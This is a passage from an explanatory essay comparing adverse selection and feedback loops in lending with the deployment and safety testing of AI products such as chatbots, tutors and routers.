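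Misuse can follow the same pattern even when prices play no part. Suppose two chatbots each have 500,000 users, 50 of whom want help with a crime. The first chatbot improves its safeguards, and 40 of its 50 such users move to the second. The second now has 90 of them, although its safeguards haven't changed and its users as a whole look the same as before. Its earlier safety test would understate the harm it now does. A lender's defaults can rise in the same way when a rival starts screening more carefully.

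In other cases, an AI system changes its own data without anyone choosing to use it. Gao and colleagues trained a router to choose between a small language model's fast and slow modes for each question. The router picked a mode five times per question, and the mode that gave the best answer became the example for its next round of training. A router that picked the slow mode more often therefore produced more examples in which the slow mode won. The questions never changed and nobody had private information, so this was feedback without adverse selection. The feedback also helped slightly, raising the average score, after a penalty for length, from 0.483 to 0.500.

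A system can also change the outcomes it predicts, even when the people stay the same. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) describes a model that predicts who will become a homeowner and helps lenders decide who gets a loan. In the example, low-income applicants have a 30% chance of buying a home without a loan and about an 81% chance with one. If lenders used to approve 30% of these applicants, about 45% became homeowners. If the model leads lenders to approve 90%, 76% do. The model's forecast is then far too low only because lenders approved more applicants.

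Trials can help identify what has changed if they report how many people used a system separately from its effect on them. Suppose a school offers an AI tutor to 1,000 randomly chosen pupils, and 400 use it. The 1,000 score 2 points higher on average than pupils who weren't offered it. If the tutor did nothing for those who ignored it, it raised its users' scores by an average of 5 points. Now suppose a second school finds a gain of only 1 point. Perhaps half as many pupils used the tutor, or perhaps as many used it but it helped them half as much. The second school can't work out which from the first school's result, but it can if it recorded who used the tutor.

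Even if the tutor did help its users less, that wouldn't be enough to show adverse selection, because the second school's pupils might be studying different material.

### Which lessons carry over?

The most widely useful lesson from lending is to test a product on people who have chosen it under launch conditions. A company that tests a chatbot on paid volunteers learns how it handles their questions, but not who will use it once it is free and easy to find. Random assignment within the group of volunteers doesn't reveal this either, just as a lender can't learn from a trial by post who would apply through an app.

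Retraining on new users has the same limits for other AI systems as it does in lending. It can make a system's predictions accurate for its current users, but it doesn't make those users cheap or safe to serve. If the system refuses some requests, the provider may never learn which of them were harmless.

The comparison fails where people have no choice about using a system, or have no relevant private knowledge. If a hospital runs an AI model on every chest scan, patients can't choose whether it is used. The model may still do badly because the hospital has a new scanner or older patients, but those differences are often recorded, and the hospital can test the model on its own scans before relying on it. An owner's private knowledge matters less when a buyer can value the item well without it. A more recent version of the study by Buchak and colleagues suggests that dealers have traditionally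 bought and resold more cars than homes partly because cars are more alike and easier to price.

Feedback is also faster in many AI products than in lending. A company can measure the cost of a subscriber within a month and see at once whether a programmer's code runs, whereas a lender waits months for defaults. Zillow's feedback was slower, more like a lender's. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers took more than three months to resell about half of their homes, long enough for a fast-growing company to buy thousands more at the wrong price. Some harms from AI are also slow to appear, such as a security flaw in code that passed every test.

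The cost of a mistake also matters. In the break-even example, a default costs so much that doubling the default rate from 5% to 10% turns a profit into a loss. If a product instead earns $1 from each success and loses $1 on each failure, the same doubling in its failure rate only reduces its average profit from 90 cents to 80. A film recommendation service can tolerate a large change in its users because each bad recommendation costs it little.

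Misuse of an AI system can be a worse problem than bad loans. A lender can firmly limit its losses by capping how much it lends. A staged launch of an AI system limits the number of users, but one user who gets help with a serious crime can do more harm than the provider earns from all the others, and much of that harm falls on people who never used the product.
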